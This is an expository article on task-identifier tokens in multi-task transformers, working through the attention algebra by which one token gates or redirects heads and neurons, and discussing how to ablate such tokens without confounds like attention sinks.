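# Task-identifier tokens and internal routing in multi-task transformers: what ablation can show

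## Task-identifier tokens and the meanings of routing

A multi-task transformer is a neural network that performs several tasks with one set of weights. Often the main input does not show which task to perform. *Google's Multilingual Neural Machine Translation System* (Johnson, Schuster and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of the English sentence "Hello, how are you?" as input to a model that can translate into many languages. With a tag in front that means "into Spanish", the correct output is "Hola, ¿cómo estás?". If only that one symbol were changed, to a French tag, the correct output would be "Bonjour, comment allez-vous ?" and the Spanish greeting would be an error.

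That symbol is a task token, meaning an input token, or a learned vector looked up by task number, that specifies which task to perform. Researchers can easily delete it or swap it for another and compare the outputs, but it is harder to find out what the swap changes inside the network. The Spanish and French tags might activate largely different parts of the network, or the same parts might handle both languages and treat the tag as one more piece of data. The word "routing" suggests the first possibility, but researchers use it for several arrangements that have little in common.

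### The parts of a transformer

The network first splits its input into tokens, which may be words, fragments of words or the cells of a puzzle grid. It then replaces each token with an embedding, a vector of a few hundred numbers learned in training. It embeds task tokens the same way, so a token meaning "into Spanish" becomes another vector in the sequence, with its own position.

Each position then carries a running vector, the residual stream, through all the layers. A layer reads the vector, computes something from it and adds the result back. In outline (most designs also rescale the vector along the way):

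$$x \leftarrow x + \text{attention}(x), \qquad x \leftarrow x + \text{feedforward}(x)$$

Because the contributions add up, a researcher can leave one out and see what the rest produce without it.

Attention is the only operation that moves information from one position to another. An attention head multiplies the vector at each position by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at position *i* with the key at every position *j* within its reach, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and returns the weighted sum of the values:

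$$\alpha_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, v_j$$

Here *d* is the length of a query vector. Queries and keys determine where a head reads from, and values determine what it brings back. This split matters for task tokens because where a head reads from can depend on one kind of information and not another. A proof in *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers* (2026) relies on this split. In the proof, the query and key matrices of one head ignore the words that fill a sentence template, so the head's attention weights depend only on the template. In models that generate text from left to right, a position can read only from itself and earlier positions.

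A feed-forward block follows attention and works on each position separately. It expands the vector into a longer list of numbers, called neurons, passes them through a simple nonlinear function and compresses them back. The baseline network in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), the paper that introduced Google's T5 model, has vectors of 768 numbers, 3,072 neurons in each feed-forward block and 12 heads in each attention mechanism. It has 12 layers that read the input (the encoder) and 12 that write the output (the decoder). This network is small by present standards, but it has 432 heads and about 74,000 neurons, any of which could matter more for one task than for another. Below, heads, neurons, whole feed-forward blocks and the "experts" of certain larger models all count as components.

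At the end, the network converts the final vector into an output distribution, a probability for every token in its vocabulary. For the speech model Whisper, *Improving Rare-Word Recognition of Whisper in Zero-Shot Settings* (2025) writes this distribution as

$$p_i = P(y_i \mid y_{<i}, h, c)$$

where $y_{<i}$ stands for the tokens already produced, $h$ for the encoded audio and $c$ for the prompt tokens, with the task tokens among them. Changing the task means changing $c$ and leaving $h$ alone.

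### The forms a task token takes

The simplest task identifier is ordinary text. T5 receives "translate English to German: That is good." and learns to output "Das ist gut." The prefix is several tokens long and uses the same vocabulary as the sentence that follows it.

Translation systems more often use a single artificial token. Johnson and colleagues put one at the start of the source sentence to specify the target language, and the model had to infer the source language. They omitted the token when they trained models with several source languages and English as the only target, because the target language was always the same. Their network was an LSTM, an older recurrent design, but transformer systems adopted the same method unchanged.

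OpenAI's Whisper uses a short sequence of special tokens to specify the task. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes speech processing as a "one-to-many mapping", because the same recording can call for a transcript in the language spoken or for an English translation. The decoder gets one of 99 language tokens, then a token for transcription or translation, then a no-timestamps token if the user doesn't want timestamps. In training, the model also learns to predict the language token from the audio. Whisper translates only into English, while OWSM, an open counterpart presented in *Reproducing Whisper-Style Training Using an Open-Source Toolkit and Publicly Available Data* (2023), has a separate translation token for each target language.

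Some small puzzle-solving networks use a learned vector as the task token, rather than a word or symbol. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) introduced the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), a network of about 7 million parameters that applies the same two layers repeatedly. One of its benchmarks is ARC, a collection of puzzles in which two or three pairs of coloured grids illustrate a rule and the solver must apply the rule to a new grid. TRM keeps a table of learned vectors, one for each augmented version of each puzzle. Augmentation means permuting the colours and shifting, rotating or reflecting the grids. With 960 puzzles and 1,000 augmentations of each, the table would hold nearly a million task tokens, compared with six in the next example.

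Li and McClelland (2022), in *Systematic Generalization and Emergent Structures in Transformers Trained on Structured Tasks*, trained one- and two-layer transformers to copy, reverse, group or sort sequences of coloured shapes. Each task token is a one-hot vector, with a one in the task's slot and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying it by the embedding matrix selects one learned vector, as the table look-up in TRM does. Each training sequence appeared under all six tasks, with a different target for each. This design isolates the task token well, because nothing else in the input identifies the task.

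Many other systems have no token that names the task. A large language model can read the demonstration pairs of an ARC puzzle in its prompt and infer the rule from them. Its task signal, meaning the information about the task in the activations at a given layer and position, then comes from many tokens, so a researcher has no single token to remove. The recursive models, by contrast, never see the demonstrations at test time, as Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues (2026) explain in *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models*. Each pair becomes a separate training example, and the puzzle embedding is the only channel from the demonstrations to the test grid. So although ARC is a test of inferring rules from examples, TRM and its relatives look up a stored vector that was learned from those examples during training.

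*From Heads to Neurons* (2026) studies a vision-language model that answers questions, reads text and writes captions for a shared set of images. In an ordinary prompt, the text that accompanies the image can specify the task but may also carry content, so removing it could remove both.

### Three meanings of routing

In the oldest and simplest sense of routing, the programmer writes a fixed rule by which the task number determines the module. Johnson and colleagues describe earlier translation systems with a separate decoder for each target language, so a request for Spanish ran the Spanish decoder. The route can be read from the code, so no experiment is needed to find it. A model can also combine fixed and learned routing. Palmeira Ferraz (2023), in *Efficient Compression of Multitask Multilingual Speech Models*, adds gated language-specific layers to a small Whisper model. The language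 determines which extra layers are available, and the gates regulate their use.

Mixture-of-experts (MoE) transformers have explicit, learned routing. These models contain many feed-forward blocks, called experts, and a small router sends each token to a few of them, or to just one in the Switch Transformer. As *Task-Conditioned Routing Signatures in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) points out, the router acts on the vector at that position, which depends on the token and its context, so a request for code and a request for a story may use different experts even though the router has no list of tasks. Whether a task token affects the choice of experts therefore has to be tested, even in an MoE model.

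Routers also differ in granularity. *Monkey Jump* (2026), which applies routing to lightweight add-on modules, distinguishes routing each token by its own vector from routing a whole sequence by the vector of its last token. Experts can also specialise without task labels. *EMO* (2026) obtains groups of experts that match high-level tasks by making all tokens in a document draw on a shared pool of experts during training.

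Implicit routing is the hardest sense to define precisely. In a dense network, one without experts, every head and every neuron runs on every input, so there is no choice to record. Still, a head may contribute a great deal to the output under one task and almost nothing under another. Johnson and colleagues counted it as an advantage of their tag that nobody had to decide in advance which parameters would serve which language, but this also means that nobody knows after training which parameters do.

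There is some reason to think that parts of dense networks specialise in different functions. *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers* (2023) grouped the neurons of pre-trained models by function and found that disturbing a group significantly affected that group's function. This shows that the models have specialised parts, but not that a task token activates them.

For all three arrangements, it matters whether "used" means "active" or "needed". *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?* (2026) shows this in a transformer variant where each sublayer takes a learned, weighted mix of earlier outputs instead of their plain sum. In the feed-forward sublayers, the current block's output received an average weight of 0.603, and removing it lowered log-probability by 1.25. The original token embedding received less than half that weight, but removing it lowered log-probability by 6.38.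 Another source, with an average weight between 0.085 and 0.099, had no detectable causal role. Ranking the sources by average weight would therefore have put them in the wrong order of importance. Logs of expert choices and pictures of attention can mislead in the same way, so internal routing needs to be defined by what happens when a component is disabled.

### Task dependence and internal routing

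Task dependence is the fact that outputs change when the task token changes. In symbols, for some input *x* and two tasks *t* and *t′*,

$$P(y \mid x, t) \neq P(y \mid x, t')$$

The claim concerns inputs and outputs only, and one can establish it without opening the model.

Internal routing occurs when the task signal changes which components causally contribute to the output. Disabling component *k* under task *t* changes the output by $\Delta_k(t)$. Internal routing requires that the pattern of these values across components differs between tasks *t* and *t′* because of the task signal. If the tasks come with different inputs, such as German audio for one and French audio for the other, the inputs could cause the difference instead.

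A network's answers can depend completely on the task token without any internal routing. Suppose a model has two tasks, "add 3" and "add 5", and a single adding circuit that takes the input as one operand and the task token's vector as the other. Swapping the tokens changes every answer, but the same components do the same job under both tasks, and disabling the circuit ruins both. In *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) suggest a broadly similar picture of TRM, in which the puzzle embedding would act as a key to a stored "program" and the small network as a shared interpreter. They add that they have not checked this by examining internal representations.

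Conversely, internal routing can differ between tasks without affecting the output, at least on some inputs. Copying and sorting give the same result when the sequence is already in order, so swapping their task tokens would not change the output, even if the model used quite different heads for each task.

Ablation can understate a head's causal contribution because other heads can take over the work of disabled ones, as *Do Multilingual LLMs have specialized language heads?* (2026) notes in summarising earlier work. A small $\Delta_k$ is therefore weaker evidence that a head is dispensable than a large $\Delta_k$ is that the head contributes.

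### Ablation probing

To probe a task token by ablation, a researcher takes a trained model with frozen weights and removes, blanks or replaces the token. The researcher keeps the rest of the input the same and records how the output changes. If the replacement is another task's valid token, the ablation is a swap. Roye-Azar and colleagues gave a public TRM checkpoint blank or random puzzle numbers without changing the grids or weights, and its accuracy fell to zero.

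In this field, "probing" more commonly means training a small classifier to read a property, such as the current task, from a network's activations. A successful classifier shows that the information is present at that layer. It does not show whether later layers use it, since a network may carry information that never affects its answer. In the adding example, a classifier could easily recover the task from the vectors, but this would not be evidence of separate routes.

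In many papers, "ablation" also means training a new model without some part and comparing the scores. Jolicoeur-Martineau reports that TRM reaches 87.4% on hard Sudoku puzzles and 79.9% without a running average of its weights, with each figure coming from a separate training run. In their "controlled ablations", Shakhvalieva and colleagues likewise retrain the model with one factor changed. In the T5 experiments, the exact wording of the task prefix had limited impact, but the wording was a setting chosen before training, so this result does not justify rewording the prefix of a model that has already learned a different one.

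Retraining a model without the tag lets its weights adapt to the tag's absence. A translation model trained from the start without target-language tags would have to learn some compromise, perhaps defaulting to the most frequent language in its data. A model that loses the tag only after training has not adapted in this way, because it was trained only on inputs with a tag. Its output therefore reflects both the missing information and the unfamiliar input.

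## How a single token can redirect a transformer's computation

A task token that occupies its own position can affect the rest of the sequence only through attention. Li and McClelland rely on this when they look for task-conditioned computation in the attention layers of their small models. This section therefore starts with one attention head, at one position, that can attend to a task token. Some short algebra for this case rules out one effect that a reader might expect the token to have.

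### One head and one task token

Let $s_{ij} = q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}$ be the score that position *i* gives to content position *j*, and let $s_{i,\text{task}}$ be the score it gives to the task token. The task token adds one term to the top of the head's weighted average and one to the bottom:

$$\text{output}_i = \frac{e^{s_{i,\text{task}}}\, v_{\text{task}} + \sum_j e^{s_{ij}}\, v_j}{e^{s_{i,\text{task}}} + \sum_j e^{s_{ij}}}$$

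Write $\lambda_i$ for the attention that position *i* pays to the token:

$$\lambda_i = \frac{e^{s_{i,\text{task}}}}{e^{s_{i,\text{task}}} + \sum_j e^{s_{ij}}}$$

The content tokens share the remaining $1-\lambda_i$, and the output splits in two:

$$\text{output}_i = (1-\lambda_i)\, c_i + \lambda_i\, v_{\text{task}}, \qquad c_i = \frac{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}}\, v_j}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}}}$$

Here $c_i$ is what the head would return from the content alone. In *Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning*, He, Ma and colleagues (2021) derived this identity for prefix-tuning and interpreted $\lambda$ as a gate that blends the original output with a modification. Prefix-tuning adapts a frozen model to a new task by placing learned key and value vectors in front of the input's own at every layer. The identity also holds for an ordinary task token, because it only rearranges the softmax.

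The token cannot alter the proportions inside $c_i$. The ratio between the weights on two content tokens *j* and *k* is $e^{s_{ij}-s_{ik}}$, which has no term for the task token. In the first layer, the queries and keys at content positions come from the content embeddings alone, so the ratio is the same under every task. Suppose a first-layer head would divide its attention 0.75 to 0.25 between two words without a task token. A task token that takes 90% of the attention leaves them with 0.075 and 0.025, still a ratio of three to one. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023) made this argument for prefixes in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* and checked it on the first layer of Meta's language model LLaMA. They found that the relative attention over the content did not change and that the prefix shifted the output in a constant direction.

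The input's content controls how strongly the task token affects each position. The gate $\lambda_i$ depends on the query at position *i* and on the competing content scores, so within one head, a verb and a comma can receive different amounts of the same task vector. A layer with twelve heads has twelve gates and twelve task vectors, so the weighted sum of those vectors can point in different directions at different positions.

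### Suppressing a head

Suppose the exponentiated content scores at some position sum to 1 and the task token's exponentiated score is 9. Then $\lambda = 9/(9+1) = 0.9$, and the head passes on only a tenth of the content's usual contribution. If another task's token has an exponentiated score of 1/9, $\lambda$ is 0.1 and the head passes on nine tenths, nine times as much. The raw scores are only about 2.2 and −2.2. Since each head has its own query and key matrices, one token can suppress some heads and have little effect on others.

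A suppressed head's remaining contribution depends on $v_{\text{task}}$. If that vector is close to zero, the head adds almost nothing, and disabling it under the first task would barely change the output. If the vector is large, the head has mostly stopped carrying content but still adds a nearly constant vector. Later layers may need that vector, in which case setting the head's output to zero would have a large effect. A large $\lambda$ does not by itself show a task-specific effect, because many trained models attend heavily to their first token whatever it is, a pattern known as an attention sink.

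Long inputs make suppression harder, because every content token adds a term to the denominator of $\lambda$. With 100 content tokens that each contribute 1, the task token needs an exponentiated score of 900 to keep $\lambda$ at 0.9, and with 10,000 it needs 90,000. The raw score therefore has to rise from 6.8 to 11.4. A model could learn to produce this increase, but one trained only on short inputs may not have. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) makes the same point about prefixes in general, whose share of attention shrinks when the input is long relative to the prefix. A task token is usually a prefix of length one, so its influence could plausibly fade on inputs much longer than those seen in training.

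### Switching neurons on and off

The simplest nonlinear function in a feed-forward block is the rectifier, which passes a positive number through and turns a negative one into zero. Consider a rectified neuron that reads a single number from the attention output, and leave the residual connection aside for the moment. Let $\lambda$ be 0.5 and the content value 0.4. If the task value is +1, the neuron receives

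$$0.5 \times 0.4 + 0.5 \times 1 = 0.7$$

and outputs 0.7. If the task value is −1, it receives −0.3 and outputs 0. Now raise the content value to 0.6. The outputs become 0.8 and 0. The neuron passes on changes in the content under one task only, and under the other the content value would have to exceed 1 before anything came through.

In a full layer the neuron also reads the residual stream $x_i$, with a vector of weights *w* and a constant *b*. The task token's contribution can be grouped with the constant:

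$$w \cdot \big(x_i + (1-\lambda_i)c_i + \lambda_i v_{\text{task}}\big) + b = w \cdot \big(x_i + (1-\lambda_i)c_i\big) + \big(b + \lambda_i\, w \cdot v_{\text{task}}\big)$$

Here $c_i$ and $v_{\text{task}}$ are the vectors after the head's output matrix has mapped them back to the width of the residual stream. So the token changes each neuron's threshold. Because every neuron has its own *w*, the same task vector makes some neurons easier to activate and others harder. Two task tokens can therefore activate different sets of neurons on the same content. Normalisation complicates the arithmetic by rescaling the vector before it reaches the neuron, and the smoother activation functions in many current models switch off gradually instead of at zero. In a mixture-of-experts model, the shifted vector also reaches the router, so the token can change which expert is used.

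Petrov and colleagues found a possible example in a transformer with one layer and four heads. They trained it on sequences of digits, each followed by one of four answers: the digits in ascending order, the digits in descending order, every digit plus one, or every digit plus two. The input did not indicate which answer was expected, and the trained model scored about 25% on each task. They then froze the weights and learned a prefix of length one for each task. With the matching prefix, accuracy rose to between 90% and 98%.

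One of the four heads attended first to the large digits, one attended first to the small digits, and the other two attended to the digits in order. Petrov and colleagues suggest that the heads prepare all four answers in parallel and that the prefix's vector determines which answer the feed-forward block passes on. To support this, they plotted two randomly chosen dimensions of the attention output at the last input position. The points formed a cluster for each task when the inputs had prefixes, but without a prefix their positions did not indicate the coming answer.

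The first version of the paper concluded from this that the prefix acts as a "task selector". Petrov's doctoral thesis, *Universal In-context Approximation* (2025), says only that it may act as one. This caution seems right because the algebra already guarantees that each prefix will shift the activations. We would therefore expect clusters whether or not the feed-forward block selects among finished answers. A more direct test would be to disable the large-digits head under each prefix in turn and see whether only descending sorting gets worse.

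### Redirecting attention in later layers

The restriction on relative weights is strict only in the first layer. After that, each content position holds some of the task vector, and the second layer computes its queries and keys from the altered vectors. Petrov and colleagues work out the second-layer scores in a simplified network, with no feed-forward block, residual connection or normalisation between the two attention layers. Let *H* combine the second layer's query and key matrices with the scaling factor, and write *v* for the first layer's task vector. The score before the softmax is

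$$s_{ij} = \big((1-\lambda_i)c_i + \lambda_i v\big)^{\top} H \,\big((1-\lambda_j)c_j + \lambda_j v\big)$$

Multiplying out gives four terms. If $\lambda$ is the same at every position, two of them do not vary with *j*, and the softmax cancels them. The rest is

$$(1-\lambda)^2\, c_i^{\top} H c_j + \lambda(1-\lambda)\, v^{\top} H c_j$$

The left-hand term is the original match between two pieces of content, scaled down. The right-hand term is new and measures how well each content token matches the task vector.

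For example, suppose two content tokens, *a* and *b*, match the query equally well, and $\lambda$ is 0.5. If $v^{\top} H c$ is +4 for *a* and −4 for *b*, the new term adds 1 to the score for *a* and subtracts 1 from the score for *b*. Of the attention the head gives these two tokens, 88% then goes to *a* and 12% to *b*. A task whose vector points the opposite way reverses the split, so the same head, with the same weights, takes most of its information from a different place in the input.

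This mechanism is also limited because the new term depends on *j* and not on *i*, so it adds the same preference at every query position. A task token could make a head attend more to large digits than to small ones, but it could not use this mechanism to turn a head that attends to digits equal to the current one into a head that attends to the next digit up. That rule depends on both positions, and *H* has not changed. Retraining the weights can change *H*. In a real network the limit is looser, because neurons in the feed-forward block between attention layers can switch on and off with the task and change the content vectors themselves.

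If redirection starts in the second layer, extra heads should help a multi-task model more there than in the first layer. Li and McClelland found that two-layer models generally did perform better with the extra heads in the second layer, but they attribute this instead to several of their tasks sharing an initial grouping step. The Tiny Recursive Model applies its two layers repeatedly, so the first-layer restriction covers only a small part of its computation.

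### The token as a fixed set of keys and values

In a model that generates text from left to right, a task token at the first position can attend only to itself. Its attention weight on itself is 1 in every head, so its vector after every layer depends only on the token and the model's parameters. The token's keys and values are therefore the same whatever content follows. In a model with 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers, with keys and values of the same total width, they amount to $12 \times 2 \times 768 = 18{,}432$ numbers. A researcher could compute these once, drop the token from the input, supply the stored keys and values in its place, and get the same outputs at the content positions.

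*A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) proves the equivalence by induction over layers for prompts of any length. The proof requires the content to keep the position numbers it had when the prompt was there, because otherwise its queries and keys may change. If the model encodes relative distance, the distances between the content and the stored keys must stay the same. Replacing one token with another meets this condition automatically, but deleting the token can shift the whole input by one place.

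A task token in the first position of such a model therefore cannot hold any information about the input. It provides a head in the eighth layer with the same key and value for every sentence. The head may well use the token differently for different sentences, but only because the content tokens produce different queries and competing attention scores.

The 18,432 numbers also cannot vary independently, because they all derive from one embedding of 768 numbers. Prefix-tuning removes this constraint by learning the vectors for each layer separately. *Prefix-Tuning* (2021) reports that performance dropped significantly when only the embedding layer was trainable, and ranks the methods from least to most expressive as a prompt of ordinary tokens, learned embeddings, and a full prefix. Any limit on what prefixes can do to a given model therefore also applies to task tokens, but a demonstration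 of what prefixes can do may not apply to a single token.

In Whisper, the keys and values of the translation token can differ from one recording to the next, even though the decoder works from left to right. The translation token comes after a language token and can attend to it. Each decoder layer also has a second attention step, cross-attention, which gives every token position, including those of the task tokens, access to the encoded audio.

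### Bidirectional encoders and added vectors

Translation systems often place the target-language tag in the encoder, where every position can attend to every other. In the first layer, as before, the tag's key and value come from its embedding, and the proportions among content tokens stay fixed. But the tag's position also attends to the sentence in that layer, so from the second layer on its keys and values depend on the sentence. The decomposition into $(1-\lambda_i)c_i + \lambda_i v_{\text{task}}$ still holds in every layer, but $v_{\text{task}}$ is no longer constant, and other positions can receive a different vector from the tag for a question than for a statement.

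Swapping the tag in an encoder therefore changes more than a block of constants, because it affects both the task information stored at the tag's position and what the network computes about the sentence there. Petrov and colleagues make a similar distinction for left-to-right models. Their results on prompts need not hold when the prompt follows the content, because the prompt's vectors in deeper layers then depend on everything before it.

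A designer can also do without a separate position and add a task vector *e* to the embedding at every content position, much as many transformers add information about word order. With *H* now taken from the first layer, the scores there become

$$(x_i + e)^{\top} H (x_j + e) = x_i^{\top} H x_j + x_i^{\top} H e + e^{\top} H x_j + e^{\top} H e$$

The second and fourth terms are the same for every *j*, so they cancel in the softmax. The third term varies with *j*, so it can favour one content token over another. An added vector can therefore redirect attention in the first layer, one layer sooner than a separate token can.

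An added vector, however, cannot absorb attention, because it has no position of its own and therefore no $\lambda$. To suppress a head, it would have to direct the head's attention to an uninformative content token. The vector reaches the neurons of the first feed-forward block both directly, through the residual stream, and through the heads. This makes it harder to study, because researchers cannot cut it off from the rest of the network by blocking a single position.

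### What a prefix can teach a frozen model

Petrov and colleagues tested whether the restriction on relative attention limits what a trained model can learn through a prefix. They trained a transformer with one layer and one head to sort ten digits into ascending order, which it did correctly 91% of the time. When they retrained all its weights on descending order, it reached 85%. When they instead froze the original weights and learned a prefix of length one for the same task, it scored 0%. The attention maps suggest that the prefix failed because the model still attended first to the smallest digits, as it had before, whereas the retrained model attended first to the largest.

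Prefixes did better when the new task combined familiar ones. In a 40-layer model trained on the same four tasks on digits, a prefix reached 93% on sorting the digits and then adding one to each. On a counting task, which required replacing each digit with the number of times it occurred, a prefix reached only 1%. The number of trainable parameters does not explain this failure. In a smaller, 4-layer model, LoRA, which adds small trainable corrections to the weight matrices, reached 92% on the counting task, while a prefix with the same number of parameters scored 0%.

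These are toy networks, and Petrov and colleagues have since weakened their general claim. In the abstract of the first version, they called prefix-tuning "strictly less expressive" than retraining all the weights and wrote that it "cannot learn" tasks that need new attention patterns. In April 2024 they changed these phrases to "potentially less expressive" and "may not be able to learn".

In all these experiments, the prefix was trained after the weights, whereas a task token is usually part of training from the start, so the weights can adapt to it. A model that has to sort in both directions can develop one head for each, as the four-task model did even without a task token. So the failure to learn descending order mostly doesn't apply to task tokens, although the attention algebra does. The failure is more relevant when a researcher tries to add a task to a frozen model by training a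 new vector for the task-token position. Such a vector can probably call up or combine what the model already does, but it may well fail at anything else.

Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) reach a compatible conclusion in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* without looking at attention weights. They treat a trained network as a Bayesian predictor over the mixture of tasks in its training data, and a prompt as evidence that conditions the predictor. For some target tasks, no prompt provides the right evidence, and the weights have to be changed.

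### Later results on the power of prompts

*PrefixMemory-Tuning* disputes the idea that prefixes perform poorly because they cannot affect attention. In its experiments on large language models, prefixes performed poorly even though they changed the attention patterns significantly. This result is compatible with the algebra, which only prevents a prefix from changing the proportions of attention among content tokens in the first layer. A prefix can still take attention away from the content in any layer and redirect it in later ones. But the result weakens Petrov and colleagues' explanation for the poor performance, at least for large models.

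Other results concern what prompts can do in principle. Wang, Chauhan and colleagues (2023), in *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning*, proved that some sufficiently strong transformer can approximate any function in a broad class of smooth mappings between sequences, given a suitable prompt for each function. They also constructed datasets that a given single encoder layer cannot memorise, however long the prompt. *Ask, and it shall be given* proves that one finite-size transformer can compute any computable function with the right prompt.

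Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024) showed in *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* that a single attention head with fixed weights can approximate any continuous function on the surface of a sphere, given a suitable prefix. Each prefix vector acts as a control point, with a location on the sphere and an output value for that location. The head gives the most weight to the control points nearest the input and returns a weighted average of their values.

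Petrov explains that this does not contradict the earlier paper, because the construction depends on how the input attends to the prefix and does not require changing how the content tokens attend to one another. In the notation above, the construction replaces the single prefix vector in $\lambda v_{\text{task}}$ with many, so the direction of the added vector can vary with the input.

Hsu and Lai (2026) showed in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* that one attention layer with random weights can approximate a wide class of functions when given a suitable prompt of vectors. Such vectors are usually learned, but Hsu and Lai computed them by solving linear equations, without any training. The layer imitates kernel regression, a statistical method that predicts a value by averaging the known values at nearby points.

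These proofs have little bearing on what a one-token prompt does in a trained network. In the 2024 proof, the prefix length guaranteed to be sufficient grows as $\epsilon^{-(10+14m+4m^2)}$, where $\epsilon$ is the permitted error and *m* is the dimension of the sphere. For $m = 8$, the smallest dimension the theorem covers, the exponent is 378, so halving the error multiplies the guaranteed length by $2^{378}$. Much shorter prefixes may be enough in practice, but the theorem does not establish that. Petrov adds that he built the weights by hand, without normalisation or residual connections, and that nobody knows whether ordinary training produces models with this property. The survey *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (2025) also warns that such guarantees do not imply that a model can learn the required prefix.

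The constructions are still useful as examples of task dependence without routing. The 2023 paper by Petrov and colleagues contains a particularly simple one. For a vocabulary of *V* tokens, they built a transformer in which a single learned vector specifies any mapping *m* from an input token to an output token. The vector is just a list of answers,

$$\big(m(1)/V,\; m(2)/V,\; \ldots,\; m(V)/V\big)$$

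and the network looks up the entry for the current input. There are $V^V$ possible mappings, so this one network can perform an enormous number of tasks, and replacing the vector can change every answer it gives. Yet the same two heads and the same feed-forward block do the look-up each time, with attention patterns that do not depend on the mapping.

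## Choosing what replaces the token

A researcher who ablates a task token has to decide what goes in its place, and different replacements remove different things. Suppose a model has *K* tasks, and write each task's embedding as the average of all *K* embeddings plus a remainder:

$$e_t = m + d_t$$

Only the remainder $d_t$ differs between tasks. The shared part *m* and the token's position carry no information about which task to perform, but both are present in every training example, so the trained weights may depend on them. Deleting the token removes its position, *m* and $d_t$. Replacing it with a zero vector keeps the position, and replacing it with the average embedding keeps the position and *m*. Swapping in another task's token also keeps the position and *m*, but replaces $d_t$ with the other task's remainder. Damage from losing *m* or the position can easily be mistaken for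 task dependence.

### Deletion and attention sinks

Deleting the token and closing the gap shows how the model performs on the content alone. This is useful if users may forget the tag, but it is a poor test of whether task identity matters. In the earlier example of a head whose task token absorbs 90% of the attention, deletion lets the content through at ten times the strength that later layers received in training. This would happen even if every task's token took the same 90% and had the same value vector, so that the head treated all tasks alike.

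Attention sinks make heads like this common in real models. As Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) explain in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, a head that finds nothing relevant still has to put its attention somewhere, because the weights must sum to one. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) report that almost 80% of the attention in a typical prompt to Meta's Llama 3.1 405B goes to the start token, which only marks the beginning of the text. They also describe a head in Google's Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the start token. The start token has the shortest value vector in their example, so the head adds very little when it attends there.

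A task token that always comes first is in the position where an attention sink tends to form. Barbero and colleagues trained language models of about 120 million parameters in several ways, then removed the start token at test time. They counted a head as having a sink if it gave the first token an average attention weight above 0.3. In a model trained with the start token always first, removing it cut the share of heads with a sink from 90.84% to 0.05% and raised the loss, the average negative log-probability of the correct next token, from 2.69 to 7.56. The typical probability of the correct token therefore fell by a factor of about 130. In a model trained without a fixed start token, removal changed the loss only from 2.69 to 2.70, and about 65% of heads had a sink at the first position with or without the token.

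The start token was the same in every training sequence, so it carried no information about the text. The damage came entirely from putting the model off-distribution, outside the range of states covered in training. By the same mechanism, a model could fail when a researcher deleted its task token, even if its output did not depend on which task token it received. Barbero and colleagues did not test task tokens, and their models were small, but a task token that always comes first meets the same condition.

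Xiao and colleagues found a similar dependence in a 160-million-parameter model trained with a learned placeholder at the start of every sample. Its perplexity, the exponential of the loss, rose from 18 to 1,235 when it could not attend to the placeholder. When an ordinary model could not attend to the first tokens, its perplexity rose only from 18 to 28.

The effect of removing the start token varies a great deal among larger models. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, removed it from several models and tested them on texts of up to 64 tokens. In Mistral-7B, the share of sink heads fell from 87.45% to 1.87%, yet the loss improved slightly, from 2.44 to 2.39. In Llama-3.1-8B, the sink weakened only in the first two layers, but the loss rose from 2.66 to 2.79. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) reports worse perplexity without the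 start token for every Gemma model it covers. Whether the sink survives is therefore not proof of whether the removal harmed the model, so researchers have to check each model they study.

Peng and colleagues also explain how Llama rebuilds the sink. The first position can attend only to itself, so its attention output comes from one token instead of a blend of several. Feed-forward blocks amplify this signal into a vector with a very large norm that points in nearly the same direction whatever the token is. Deleting the token could therefore cause a further problem, because the first word of the content moves into that position. The word may then become a sink and have its meaning swamped by the fixed vector, which alone could cause a translation error at the first word.

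### Keeping the position filled

An ablation can control for the sink by keeping a token in the position and changing only its identity. Xiao and colleagues did something close to this with Llama-2-13B, which read a 65,000-token book through a window of 1,024 tokens. Perplexity was 5,158 once the window had moved past the opening, but 5.40 when they kept the first four tokens in view along with the most recent 1,020. Replacing those four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so nearly all the damage came from losing the positions rather than the original words.

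A line break may be less harmless in a multi-task model than in Llama-2. According to Xiao and colleagues, Llama-2's developers split its training text in a way that made the first token mostly random, so the model was trained with many different tokens in that position. If a multi-task model's training inputs always began with one of six task tokens, a line break never appeared there. Another task's token is the safer choice because it did appear in that position during training.

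The same control avoids the one-position shift that deletion causes. In a model that adds a vector for each absolute position, that shift gives every word the vector for the previous position.

A researcher can also measure the effect of the position shift separately, by hiding the task token from attention in every layer while the content keeps its original position numbers. Both this procedure and ordinary deletion remove the sink, so any difference between their outputs is due to the shift. If attention depends only on relative distances, as in many current language models, the shift should not change the output.

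### Zero vectors and averages

Researchers zero a task token's embedding to see how the network behaves without it, but the zeroed position still takes part in attention. If its key is zero, its raw score is 0 and its exponentiated score is 1. If the exponentiated content scores also sum to 1, as in the 90% example, the token's share of attention would fall from 0.9 to $1/(1+1) = 0.5$, and the content's share would rise from 0.1 to 0.5, five times its share in training. The head would also receive a zero value vector, which may be something no task token has ever produced.

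In a left-to-right model without bias terms or added position embeddings, a zero vector in the first position stays zero through every layer, because each layer only multiplies it. Every attention head therefore has a zero key and a zero value at that position. Xiao and colleagues trained a model with a zero vector there from the start, so its weights could adapt to it, unlike those of a model that always had a nonzero embedding in that position.

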